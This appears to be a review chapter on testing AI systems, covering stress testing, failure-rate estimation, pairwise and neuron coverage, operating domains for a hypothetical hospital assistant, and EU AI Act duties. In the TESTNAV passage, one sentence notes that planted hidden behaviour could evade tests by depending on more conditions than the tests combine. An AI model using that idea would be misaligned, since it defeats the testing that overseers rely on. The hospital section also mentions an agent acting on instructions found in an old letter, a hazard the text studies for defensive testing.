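Adaptive stress testing searches for dangerous conditions that testers have not identified. A learning program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as errors in a truck's sensor readings of a nearby car's position. The program receives a higher reward for disturbances that are more likely to occur, and a penalty when a run ends without a collision. Over many runs, it learns to cause collisions using the most likely disturbances it can find. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes using the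 method on prototypes of ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system, to find the most likely near mid-air collisions and report them to the developers.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests it on a commercial self-driving truck system in a simulated cut-in. The paper also tests diffusion-based failure sampling, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs so far and uses the model to propose new ones.

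| Method | Simulated runs | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random sensor errors | 2,000 | None |
| Adaptive stress testing, after training | 300 | About 95% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling, after training | 300 | About 3% |

The 95% measures how well the program had learned to cause collisions, not how often the truck would crash when a vehicle cuts in on a real road. The random runs are better evidence of the collision rate. With no collisions in 2,000 runs, the rate is below 0.15% with 95% confidence. That bound applies only to the simulated sensor errors, which the researchers set to the largest that a safety specification would allow instead of measuring a real sensor.

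The two search methods also found different failures. Adaptive stress testing produced more severe collisions, but they depended on sensor errors that were much less likely, and they tended to follow the same few patterns. The diffusion method produced nine collisions that were more varied and more likely. Warner and colleagues judged four of the nine unavoidable, because the truck could not have braked hard enough, and blamed the truck's planning software for the other five.

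The number of failures found is a poor guide to reliability. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Some of the failures found are also duplicates. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of test scenarios in which only four were distinct and another 48 differed from them only in objects that did not affect the driving. A search that finds no failures does not show that failures are rare, because it may have tested the wrong conditions.

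Subset simulation is a search method that also estimates how often a failure occurs. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. Suppose testers score each simulated encounter by how close two vehicles come. They run 20,000 random encounters and find that the closest tenth come within 8 m. They then generate 20,000 variations that all come within 8 m, and find that the closest tenth of those come within 4 m. They continue until, in the fifth round, a tenth of the encounters end in a collision. The estimated probability of a collision is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

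Those five rounds take 100,000 runs. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that plain random sampling would need around ten million runs to find the same probability to within about 10%.

The method needs a score that gets steadily worse as failure approaches, and Wang and colleagues note that designing one requires detailed knowledge of how the system fails. Distance would be a poor score for a car that brakes early for every cyclist it sees but occasionally fails to see one. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that consulted industry testers of self-driving vehicles, practitioners already use similar techniques but find them hard to apply when scenarios have many variables. The resulting rate is also only as accurate as the distribution from which testers drew the first 20,000 encounters.

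### Where the frequencies come from, and what happens when they change

Some frequencies are available in public statistics, and others have to come from recordings of use. Recording conditions takes less work than testing because nobody has to judge how the system behaved. A railway could count people on the track from trains with human drivers, before the automatic system exists. Rare conditions still require many records, because estimating a frequency to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 100 sightings. For a condition found on one journey in 10,000, the railway would need records of about a million journeys.

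Where the data do not determine a frequency, Zhao suggests using a range of plausible profiles. If the railway knows only that a person is on the track in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 cases, the estimated failure rate ranges from 0.2 to 20 in 100,000, and a cautious assessor would use 20.

The way a system is used can also change after the frequencies have been measured. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes updating a profile by adding new observations to the old counts, but notes that such a profile changes slowly. Suppose the railway has records of a million cases, 1,000 of them with a person on the track. A new footpath then raises the frequency from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. After another 100,000 cases, the combined record shows 2,000 people in 1.1 million cases, or 1 in 550, which is far below the new frequency. Pooling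 data from many trains would bring in new observations faster. The railway could also drop the old counts, but its estimates for other rare conditions would become less precise.

If the testers have kept separate results for each condition, they can update the failure rate without running new tests. They replace the old frequency with the new one, and the estimate rises from 2 to 20 in 100,000. Wiesbrock similarly proposes sorting a company's existing test results into cells and weighting each cell by its frequency in use. This fails for any cell that occurs in use but has no test results to weight.

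It also fails if the situations within a condition change. If the new footpath leads to a school and the earlier tests used only adult figures, the detector may miss more than 2% of the people now present. Zhao therefore recommends listing, with every reliability claim, the changes that require a new assessment, whether in the system, its use or the way testers judge failures.

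## Combined disturbances and neuron coverage in image and text classifiers

Even if testers know how often rain and darkness coincide, they still have to find out how the two together affect a system. This is convenient to study in classifiers, which are models that assign an input to one of several categories, such as a photograph to "cat" or "lorry". Classifiers run quickly, and testers already know the right answer for each photograph, so they can try many combinations of disturbances. Some researchers have proposed a different kind of coverage, called neuron coverage, which measures how many of a network's neurons the tests activate.

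### Benchmarks that apply one disturbance at a time

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten categories, with 10,000 reserved for testing. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 disturbances, such as blur, noise and fog, to the test photographs at five strengths each. Similar benchmarks followed for handwritten digits, traffic signs and text. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) point out that these benchmarks treat each disturbance as a single unit, so testers cannot see how disturbances interact.

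CIFAR-10-C contains 75 disturbed versions of each photograph, one for each of 15 disturbances at five strengths. If the disturbances were combined, with each either absent or present at one of the five strengths, there would be 6¹⁵, or about 470 billion, combinations.

Two disturbances that are harmless on their own can cause a failure together because a classifier can often identify an input from more than one feature. It might recognise a stop sign by its colour or its lettering. Darkness hides the colour and blur hides the lettering, so the classifier loses both features only when the image is dark and blurred.

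Disturbances that are harmless individually can also cause an error together. A classifier gives each category a score and picks the highest. Suppose the right category leads by 10 points, and blur, darkness and noise each reduce that lead by 4. One disturbance leaves a lead of 6 points, and two leave a lead of 2. With all three, a wrong category is ahead by 2.

### Covering every pair of conditions

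Testers meet t-way coverage when every combination of values of any *t* conditions occurs in at least one test. Three conditions with two values each have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for 2-way, or pairwise, coverage:

| Test | Blur | Darkness | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of "yes" and "no". If the classifier fails whenever blur and darkness coincide, test 4 will reveal it. The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with two values each have 1,024 combinations, but six tests can cover every pair of values.

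The four tests never apply all three disturbances at once, so they would miss the failure in the scoring example. Only 3-way coverage guarantees finding it, and with three conditions that means running all eight combinations.

Pairwise testing assumes that most failures involve few conditions. The evidence for this comes from conventional software, where researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that most failures involved only one or two conditions. This makes sense for handwritten code. A program might crash when someone prints in landscape format on A3 paper because a programmer wrote a faulty instruction for that combination.

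A neural network has no such instruction for each case. Its scores can shift a little with every disturbance. The number of disturbances needed to change its answer depends on how far the right category's score was ahead at the start, so it can differ from one photograph to the next. NIST's finding is therefore a reason to try pairs first, but researchers have to check separately whether pairs are enough for neural networks.

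### Predicting the combinations that nobody tested

Arif and colleagues presented TestifAI in April 2026 at ICSE, a software engineering conference. It measures the effect of single disturbances and pairs, then predicts the effect of larger combinations. With three disturbances, each absent or at one of five strengths, there are 216 combinations, which are the cells of a small grid like the one for collision avoidance:

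| Disturbances applied | Combinations | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Measured |
| One | 15 | Measured |
| Two | 75 | Measured |
| Three | 125 | Predicted |

The result for each combination is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly. If disturbances acted independently, testers could predict this share by multiplying the accuracies measured under each disturbance alone. For three disturbances with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, the predicted accuracy under all three together would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. Arif and colleagues suggest checking this rule against the measured results for pairs of disturbances before relying on it.

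The rule needs a correction when the model makes mistakes on undisturbed inputs. One model in the study is right 82.2% of the time without any disturbance. Two disturbances with no effect would leave its accuracy at 82.2%, whether applied separately or together, but multiplying the two separate accuracies gives 67.6%. Dividing the product by the undisturbed accuracy corrects this for a pair of disturbances.

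TestifAI's own predictions do not use multiplication. They come from a random forest, a collection of 100 decision trees. Each tree sorts the combinations by questions such as "is blur above strength 2?" and predicts from the measured results that end up in the same group. The researchers tried it on five tasks:

| Task | Model | Accuracy without disturbance | Disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-5 | 98.4% | Brightness, zoom, motion blur, shear |
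| CIFAR-10 photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.7% | Shot noise, brightness, JPEG compression, contrast |
| Objects in street scenes | YOLOv11 | 82.2% | Shift, scale, contrast, brightness |
| Traffic signs | CNN-SE | 97.6% | Darkening, video errors, blur, overexposure |
| Whether two questions mean the same | RoBERTa | 91.2% | Synonyms, typos, contractions, punctuation |

For the text task, the strength of a disturbance is the number of edits, from one to five.

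Arif and colleagues compared the predictions with two baselines. The first was the true results, obtained by running every combination. More than 90% of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of these results, although that figure includes the 91 combinations used to train the forest. The paper's headline figure is an error below 7% when averaging over many combinations. The error was larger for the combinations that matter most, those with all three disturbances at strength 3 or above. None of these were in the forest's training data, and the error in their average accuracy reached 10.9 percentage points on the worst task.

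Leaving out the 125 triple combinations reduces the number of model runs by 58%. TestifAI can also stop a test early once the running result settles. This increased the reduction to between 62% and 83% on the four image tasks but made no difference on the text task.

The second baseline trained the forest on the same number of combinations, chosen at random from the whole grid. Starting with single disturbances and pairs gave smaller errors, and for most tasks 20% to 30% of the combinations were enough to make good predictions. The advantage held with four disturbances, where singles and pairs make up only 170 of 1,296 combinations. This is good evidence that pairs carry a lot of information about larger combinations on these tasks.

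However, a random forest cannot predict an accuracy below the lowest in its training data, because each prediction is an average of measured results. If the worst pair of disturbances leaves an accuracy of 60% and a third disturbance cuts that to 40%, a forest trained only on single disturbances and pairs will still predict at least 60%. It is therefore likely to overestimate accuracy under the most damaging combinations. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that TestifAI may misjudge effects that appear only with three or more disturbances, and found that adding some triple combinations to the training data improved the predictions. Testers could use TestifAI to identify regions that look dangerous, then run the actual tests there before citing a figure in a safety case.

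Some combinations also make the input unrecognisable even to people, in which case a wrong answer does not reveal a fault in the classifier. The number and strength of the disturbances are poor predictors of when this happens. In one example, a photograph with four disturbances and a total strength of 10 was still recognisable, while a version with three disturbances and the same total probably was not. The researchers measured how much the disturbed images differed from normal ones, but images with equal scores could be either recognisable or unrecognisable, so somebody who knows the application still has to choose the cut-off.

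### Whether pairs are enough

*TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, looked for combinations of disturbances that do a lot of damage while leaving the input close to the original. The team ran all 1,296 combinations of four disturbances on four benchmarks: photographs, pairs of questions and two sets of programming tasks. They selected a combination if no other did at least as well on both damage and similarity to the original and better on one. They did this with two measures of similarity for each benchmark, which gave eight sets of 12 to 30 combinations.

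| Benchmark | Share of selected combinations with three or four disturbances, by similarity measure |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 22% or 59% |
| Pairs of questions | 31% or 25% |
| Programming tasks (HumanEval) | 75% or 29% |
| Programming tasks (MBPP) | 75% or 37% |

Single disturbances and pairs make up 13% of all the disturbed combinations but just over half of the selected ones, so it makes sense to test them first. Testing only these would miss between a fifth and three-quarters of the selected combinations, depending on the benchmark and the measure. Someone who plants hidden behaviour in a model could also evade the tests by making that behaviour depend on more conditions than the tests combine.

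These shares are not directly comparable with NIST's finding, which is about how many conditions it takes to cause a failure. Some of the combinations that Arif and colleagues selected do little damage and were included only because they barely change the input. The text and code models were also small and several years old, so the percentages may be very different for current models.

Finding the selected combinations can still take a lot of testing. TESTNAV uses an evolutionary search, which keeps the best combinations and varies them to produce new ones. It tried between 36% and 89% of the 1,296 combinations before finding all the selected ones. On some benchmarks, a simpler search found them sooner on average.

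### What neuron coverage measures

Every method so far in this section needs a list of disturbances, and a condition missing from the list goes untested. Neuron coverage needs no such list because it measures the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced it by analogy with code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because almost any input runs all of the code. For most of the systems tested in the paper, a single random input reached 100% code coverage but activated less than 10% of the neurons.

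Neurons are the network's units, and a neuron's output is called its activation. Testers choose a threshold and calculate

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test activates above the threshold / all neurons

Here are invented activations for two images in a network with four neurons:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
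| Image B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the two images cover neurons 1, 3 and 4, so coverage is 75%. It falls to 50% with a threshold of 0.75 and rises to 100% with 0.25. The threshold also has a large effect in real networks. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the coverage of ordinary test images in eight networks. Coverage averaged 86% with a threshold of 0 and 1.2% with a threshold of 0.75.

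DeepXplore generates tests that raise coverage. It needs several networks that do the same job, such as steering a car:

1. It starts with an image on which all the networks agree.
2. It calculates how changes to the image would affect the networks' answers and the activations of their neurons.
3. It alters the image so that one network moves away from the others' answer and an inactive neuron becomes more active. Users can restrict the changes to realistic ones, such as different lighting.
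4. It repeats this until the networks disagree, and keeps the image as a test.

When the networks that DeepXplore compares disagree about an image, at least one of them is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the image by hand. DeepXplore misses errors that all the networks share. In one case it found, a network that had correctly steered left turned right into a guard rail after DeepXplore darkened the image slightly. Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks and found thousands of such errors, averaging about one a second on a laptop.

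One weakness of the analogy with code coverage is that full neuron coverage only requires each neuron to be active at least once, in any combination with the others. This is less than 1-way coverage, which also requires each neuron to be inactive at least once. A single image that activates every neuron would give 100% neuron coverage, even though the network's answer depends on which neurons are active together.

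### Whether higher neuron coverage finds more failures

If testers are to use a coverage measure for choosing tests, raising it should find more real failures than the same number of tests chosen in another way. DeepXplore found thousands of errors, but they cannot be attributed to coverage alone because the program searched for disagreements as well as inactive neurons. Pei and colleagues did compare equal numbers of tests as retraining material. Retraining a network on DeepXplore's images improved its accuracy by up to 3% more than retraining it on random or adversarial images (images altered slightly to fool a network). This result does not show that higher coverage found more failures.

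An example from AI Singapore's *Robustness Testing of AI Systems* has a similar limit. Its engineers tested a model that recognises human activities from body positions, using DeepHunter, a tool that keeps altered inputs for further alteration if they raise coverage or cause an error. They altered the inputs only by mirroring the body positions. In 5,000 rounds, the tool found 2,193 errors in the original model and 94 in a retrained version, although the two had almost the same accuracy on the ordinary test set (65.3% and 64.3%). Models with similar test accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how well they handle altered inputs. But the engineers did not run the same number of mirrored inputs without coverage guidance, so mirroring alone may have been enough to find the errors. The 2,193 errors may also have had a single cause, since they all involved the same alteration.

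Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether neuron coverage correlates with the share of images that fool a network. They took two standard methods for producing adversarial images and added a term that rewards activity spread across more neurons. By varying the term's weight and other settings, they produced 2,095 sets of 100 images each for eight networks, which read digits, classified photographs or steered a car. They then calculated the correlation for each combination of the two methods, eight networks and four thresholds.

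| Quality of the test set | Strong correlation in the hoped-for direction | Correlation in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fool the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images look | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the network's answers are spread over the categories | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Keeping every set at 100 images strengthened the design. Larger sets usually activate more neurons and contain more failures, so comparing sets of different sizes could produce a correlation between coverage and failures even if coverage were useless.

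Without the coverage term, 65% of the images fooled the network on average, compared with 35% at the highest weight. Part of that drop was to be expected, since a method that pursues two goals has less freedom to pursue either, but testers who aim for coverage face the same trade-off. The study measures defects only by how often adversarial images fool the network, so it does not show whether coverage helps to find other kinds of error. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal when generating tests, though they do not call it useless. They note that other researchers have found a similarly weak link between code coverage and defects in ordinary software.

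Other studies reached similar conclusions. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier successes probably came from searching for adversarial images, not from the high coverage that accompanied the search. For *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues retrained networks on images that DeepHunter had generated. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they found that the networks' quality did not rise with coverage, and that DeepHunter was less effective than a standard adversarial method. AI Singapore, by contrast, cites DeepHunter's developers as showing that it finds more defects than random testing. Both results can be true, because random testing is a much weaker baseline than a method designed to fool the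 network.

### Newer measures of a network's activity

Researchers responded to the criticism by designing better measures. Some measures divide each neuron's range of activation into sections and count how many sections the tests reach. Others detect activations outside the range seen in training, or record which neurons in each layer are most active. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which measures how widely the activations in each layer vary and how they vary together. It needs no threshold, and it outperformed earlier measures in their experiments.

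Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, object that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. Adding a test should never lower coverage, since it cannot undo what earlier tests exercised. If a neuron's activations on two tests are +10 and −10, their variance, which NLC uses for a single neuron, is 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

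Yuan and colleagues avoid such drops by ignoring any test that does not raise the score. The score then depends on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, it rises to 25 and then to 62.5. If +10 and −10 come first, it reaches 100 and stays there. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and found that the lowest score was up to 10.4% below the highest for the same images. NLC also has no upper limit, so testers cannot tell what share they have covered or when to stop. Although NLC adds up results from every layer, the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total in every network tested.

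They also criticise how Yuan and colleagues tested NLC. Yuan and colleagues assumed that some sets of images were better than others and checked whether NLC ranked them in that order. For example, they assumed that ordinary test images should score higher than images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answers. Kim and colleagues checked this assumption on 101 networks with planted faults. The ordinary images exposed 44 of the faults and the altered ones exposed 46. This difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it doesn't support the assumption that they are worse.

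*TESTNAV* checks seven internal measures more directly. Arif and colleagues used each as the only guide in a search for the selected combinations of disturbances in photographs. Counting sections of each neuron's range did best, eventually finding 90% of the combinations under one similarity measure and 99.3% under the other. A search that aimed directly at damage and similarity found 99.3% under both. Under the first similarity measure, the weakest guide, which tracks the most active neurons in each layer, found only about half.

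Even the good results give little evidence that the searches save effort. The searches could generate 6,480 combinations, including repeats, when only 1,296 exist. Testing them all in random order would find every selected combination after 1,296 tests. A coverage measure is worth using here only if it helps testers find the failures sooner than this would.

### Comparing coverage measures fairly

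Pairwise coverage can face the same test as neuron coverage. In the earlier example with three conditions, suppose the classifier fails whenever blur and darkness coincide. The four pairwise tests are certain to find this. Two of the eight combinations contain the failure, so four different combinations chosen at random would miss it with probability

(6/8) × (5/7) × (4/6) × (3/5) = 0.21

and find it 79% of the time. If the failure needs all three disturbances, the random tests find it half the time and the pairwise tests in the table never do. Whether pairwise coverage beats random choice therefore depends on how many conditions real failures involve. The comparison with random choice in *TestifAI* does not answer this, because it measured how well each set of tests predicted accuracy, not how many failures it found.

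A fair comparison also needs a definition of a real failure. Testers should discard inputs that a person could not classify either, and count failures with the same cause only once. Planted faults make counting easier because testers know how many there are and which ones each set of tests has exposed. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing measures on planted or real faults of many kinds, because most studies have used only adversarial images. Real faults would be more convincing, but nobody has assembled a comprehensive collection of them.

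A measure that fails this comparison may still help testers notice what they have left out. If no test combines blur with darkness, a tester knows which test to add. A list of inactive neurons is much harder to use, because testers cannot tell from it whether the missing tests involve snow, night or something that could never happen.

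## Defining the intended operating conditions of general-purpose AI

A classifier does one job, but people use the same chatbot to draft an essay, check a contract or ask about chest pain. Its use has no set limits like the mapped roads of a self-driving car or the flight envelope of an aircraft. Its operating conditions include the user, the language, the task and the length of the conversation. They also include the model's tools, its permissions and the software around it.

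*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, a 2026 paper on AI agents (language models that use software tools to carry out tasks), separates general-purpose agents from domain-specific ones, which it describes as having a fixed scope of tasks and only the tools those tasks need. These limits make their intended operating conditions much easier to write down.

### Extending the ODD beyond vehicles

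Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes borrowing the operational design domain (ODD) from automated driving. She argues that most audits measure general properties of an AI system without specifying where people will use it. In her view, a general-purpose model has too many applications for anyone to assess its risk in the abstract. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no standard assessment exists for a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf would likewise assess each application separately, even when several use the same model.

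Her ODD has five categories:

| Category | What assessors record | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use | Human health, finance, law |
| Users and agents | Everyone who uses, builds or checks the system, or whose data it handles | Doctor, patient, data labeller |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm can arise | Training data, source code, user interface |
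| Protected characteristics | Groups that the system might treat worse | Age, disability, language |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose | Data, money, staff |

Khlaaf also wants assessors to state the role of any "human in the loop", and takes nine possible roles from the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price. The person may correct errors, take over when the system fails, give reasons for a decision or protect the dignity of the people it affects. They may also bear liability, stand in for human values, slow the process down, keep a job that automation would have removed, or link the system to its users.

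The human reviewer's role affects the risk, so two hospitals could both truthfully report that a human checks the assistant's output and still have different error rates. Suppose the assistant leaves a drug allergy out of one summary in 1,000. A doctor who compares each summary with the record might catch 90% of these omissions, which leaves one in 10,000. A doctor who signs mainly so that somebody is responsible might catch only 10%, which leaves nine in 10,000.

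After choosing an application, assessors go through the categories and look for hazards, including those that arise when categories interact. For each hazard, they record its source, the event that triggers it and its possible effects. They then rate its severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). In one of Khlaaf's examples, the training data for a skin cancer classifier underrepresent some groups, so the classifier may miss cancers on non-white skin. She rates this hazard 2B, which means critical and probable. The assessors then propose mitigations, turn them into safety requirements and rate the hazard again. Testers can check each requirement under the conditions that trigger the hazard.

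The frequency rating is the weakest part, because Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihoods to future research. Her categories also mix conditions of use with things that could be harmed. They omit conversation length and include language only as a protected characteristic, though she invites organisations to add categories. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) includes rules and social context in its version of the ODD. For example, a robot that can physically cross a crowded hospital corridor is outside its ODD if hospital policy bars it at that hour.

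### A hospital assistant that summarises records

A short ODD for an invented hospital assistant could look like this:

| Condition | Inside the ODD |
|---|---|
| Users | Doctors and nurses on adult wards, logged in to the hospital's system |
| Patients | Aged 18 or over |
| Task | Summarising one patient's record and answering questions about what it contains |
| Records | Typed notes, letters and drug charts in English, up to 200 pages |
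| Length of conversation | Up to ten questions |
| Tools and permissions | A search of the open record, with no power to change it |
| Human role | A clinician checks the summary against the record before relying on it |
| Software | One named version of the model, its instructions and the search component |

Khlaaf stresses that a system can cause harm while doing exactly what its makers intended. For example, an assistant designed to summarize a medical record in one page has to leave things out, and it might omit a penicillin allergy that appears only in an old letter. A doctor who relies on the summary could then prescribe a drug that kills the patient. The assessors might rate this hazard 1D (catastrophic but remote) and add a safety requirement that every summary list every drug allergy in the record.

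To test that requirement, testers can plant an allergy near the start, middle or end of records of 20, 100 and 200 pages, in either a letter or a drug chart, which gives 18 combinations. If they run 300 tests of each combination, or 5,400 in total, and find no failures, the results could support a claim that the omission rate is below 1% for every combination.

Outside the ODD, the tests check whether the system recognises that it should stop:

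| Condition outside the ODD | What the system should do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A letter in Polish | List the letter as unread | Put the only mention of an allergy in the letter, and fail any summary that reports "no known allergies" |
| A request for a drug dose | Decline, and show what the record contains about the drug | Ask directly, then indirectly, then after nine ordinary questions |
| A child's record | Refuse to open it | Try patients aged 17 and 18, and one with no date of birth |

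*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this kind of behaviour in high-stakes fields, on the grounds that asking for clarification or abstaining is better than a confident error. Testers should also count unnecessary refusals, since an assistant that declined every request would pass all three tests.

### How one more tool changes the range

Now the hospital adds a tool that books follow-up scans. A mistake used to produce a bad summary that a clinician could correct, but with the tool it can send a patient for an unnecessary scan.

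The number of cells grows quickly. Suppose testers divided the original assistant's use into four record lengths, three kinds of document and five kinds of question, which gives 60 cells. They must now also vary the tool's response (success, refusal, an error or no reply), the clinician's approval (given, withheld or unclear) and whether the patient already has a booking. This multiplies the number of cells by 24 (4 × 3 × 2), to 1,440.

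Some failures can occur only in the new cells. If a booking succeeds but the tool's reply gets lost, the assistant may try again and book a second scan. The assistant may also read "book an urgent scan" in an old letter and make a booking that no clinician wanted. The original 60 cells also need retesting, because the assistant might now book a scan when a doctor has asked only for a summary.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents that help run computer networks, concludes that reliability depends critically on the controls around the model, especially as the model gains the power to change things. The hospital could require a clinician to press a button before the software sends any booking. Testers can check that rule in ordinary code much more easily than they can show that a language model will always wait for approval.

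### Why the deployed system needs its own tests

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, explains that the same weakness takes different forms in different products. For example, a tendency to invent facts may lead a model to make up a historical event, a customer-service chatbot to make up a refund policy, and a more autonomous agent to process the wrong refund.

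Tests of the model alone can also give the wrong failure rate. In the hospital, the search component selects which pages the model receives. If it finds the page with the allergy 98% of the time, and the model then reports the allergy 99.5% of the time, the system reports it in 97.5% of cases (0.98 × 0.995) and omits it in 2.5%. A test that always gave the model the right page would find an omission rate of only 0.5%. Other software can make the system safer than its model, for example by copying allergies directly from the drug chart.

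Singapore AISI advises evaluators to use the system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory of earlier sessions. It also advises them to isolate the test environment, so that a trial booking does not take a real patient's place. For a medical documentation system, the guidance recommends test data based on clinician-patient summaries instead of multiple-choice questions. Evaluators should map the categories and variations first, then choose cases from each. Singapore AISI calls for "sufficient coverage" but sets no criterion for it, so evaluators have to decide when they have tested enough.

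Evaluators should check both the outcome and the steps that led to it, including whether an agent did what it claims to have done. Singapore AISI suggests treating some failures as unacceptable however rare they are, and fixing and retesting the system until they no longer appear in the tests. This makes sense for a missing allergy, but 100 tests without an omission would only support the claim that the omission rate is below 3%. For less serious failures, evaluators can compare the system with an earlier version or with human performance. Testing the components separately still helps identify which one to fix.

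### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act bases its testing duties on a system's intended purpose, which the provider (the company that supplies the system) defines. The text in the European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers of high-risk systems to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended, and to evaluate the risks under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act's definition of such misuse, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*, covers use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, a nurse might ask the summarising assistant for a dose. Before release, providers must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have set in advance.

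The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in itself or its environment, and it must resist outsiders' attempts to manipulate it. Neither article mentions ODDs or specifies how much of the intended use the tests must cover.

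The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties:

| High-risk systems | Articles 9 and 15 apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| AI covered by certain EU product safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market when the duties would start to apply to it is covered only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For AI in regulated products, the Commission may also limit some requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection.

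The hospital assistant would fall under the 2028 date if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. A tool that only sorts notes for filing might not be high-risk. The Commission's classification guidelines were still in draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

The EU AI Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, so a provider could meet its own obligations while a hospital product built on its model still needed a full assessment. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) discusses the duties on robustness and cybersecurity under Article 55. The European Commission says it can enforce the duties on providers of the most advanced models from 2 August 2026.

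### Whether a narrow ODD hides the risk

A provider that writes its own ODD can choose one that is easy to cover. The hospital assistant's makers might test every cell of its ODD and report 100% coverage, even though nurses routinely ask about doses, which the ODD excludes. Suppose 10% of requests fall outside the ODD, and the assistant gives a harmful answer to 0.5% of requests inside it and 20% of those outside. Out of 1,000 requests, 4.5 lead to harmful answers inside the ODD and 20 outside, so the coverage figure applies to conditions that produce less than a fifth of the harmful answers. The AI Act only partly closes this gap, because providers must evaluate foreseeable misuse but may set their test thresholds to suit the intended purpose.

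Defenders of ODDs can reply that limits on software are easier to enforce than limits on where people drive. A login can exclude other staff, a page counter can reject long records, and an assistant without a booking tool cannot book anything. *Agentao* (2026), a design for software that controls agents, requires different levels of authority for reading and changing data. The software should refuse an action if the agent's authority for it is unclear. It should also keep enough evidence for people to reconstruct what happened.

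Limits on the task are harder to enforce because they depend on what a request means. "What do patients like this usually get?" could be a question about the record or a request for advice. If a filter blocked 90% of the outside requests in the example, harmful answers would fall from 24.5 to about 6.5 per 1,000 requests. But if it also blocked 2% of legitimate requests, 18 legitimate requests per 1,000 total would go unanswered, and some clinicians might paste the record into a public chatbot that the hospital cannot monitor.

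Monitoring can at least show how often people use the system outside its ODD. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen requests and find that 100 fall outside it, the true share is probably between 8% and 12%. The hospital can then block those uses, or add them to the ODD and test them. The logs would not show whether clinicians checked each summary against the record, so the hospital would have to observe that on the wards.

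A narrow ODD is therefore defensible if the provider reports both the coverage figure and the share of real use that falls within the ODD. A narrow ODD works for a hospital, which knows its users and can restrict what they do. The provider of a public chatbot can restrict much less, because doing so would remove most of the product's value. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes its agents as particularly well suited to open-ended uses whose inputs and tasks nobody can list in advance, and an ODD is hardest to write for those uses. OpenAI samples real ChatGPT conversations instead of trying to list the conditions.

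## OpenAI's simulation of ChatGPT deployments

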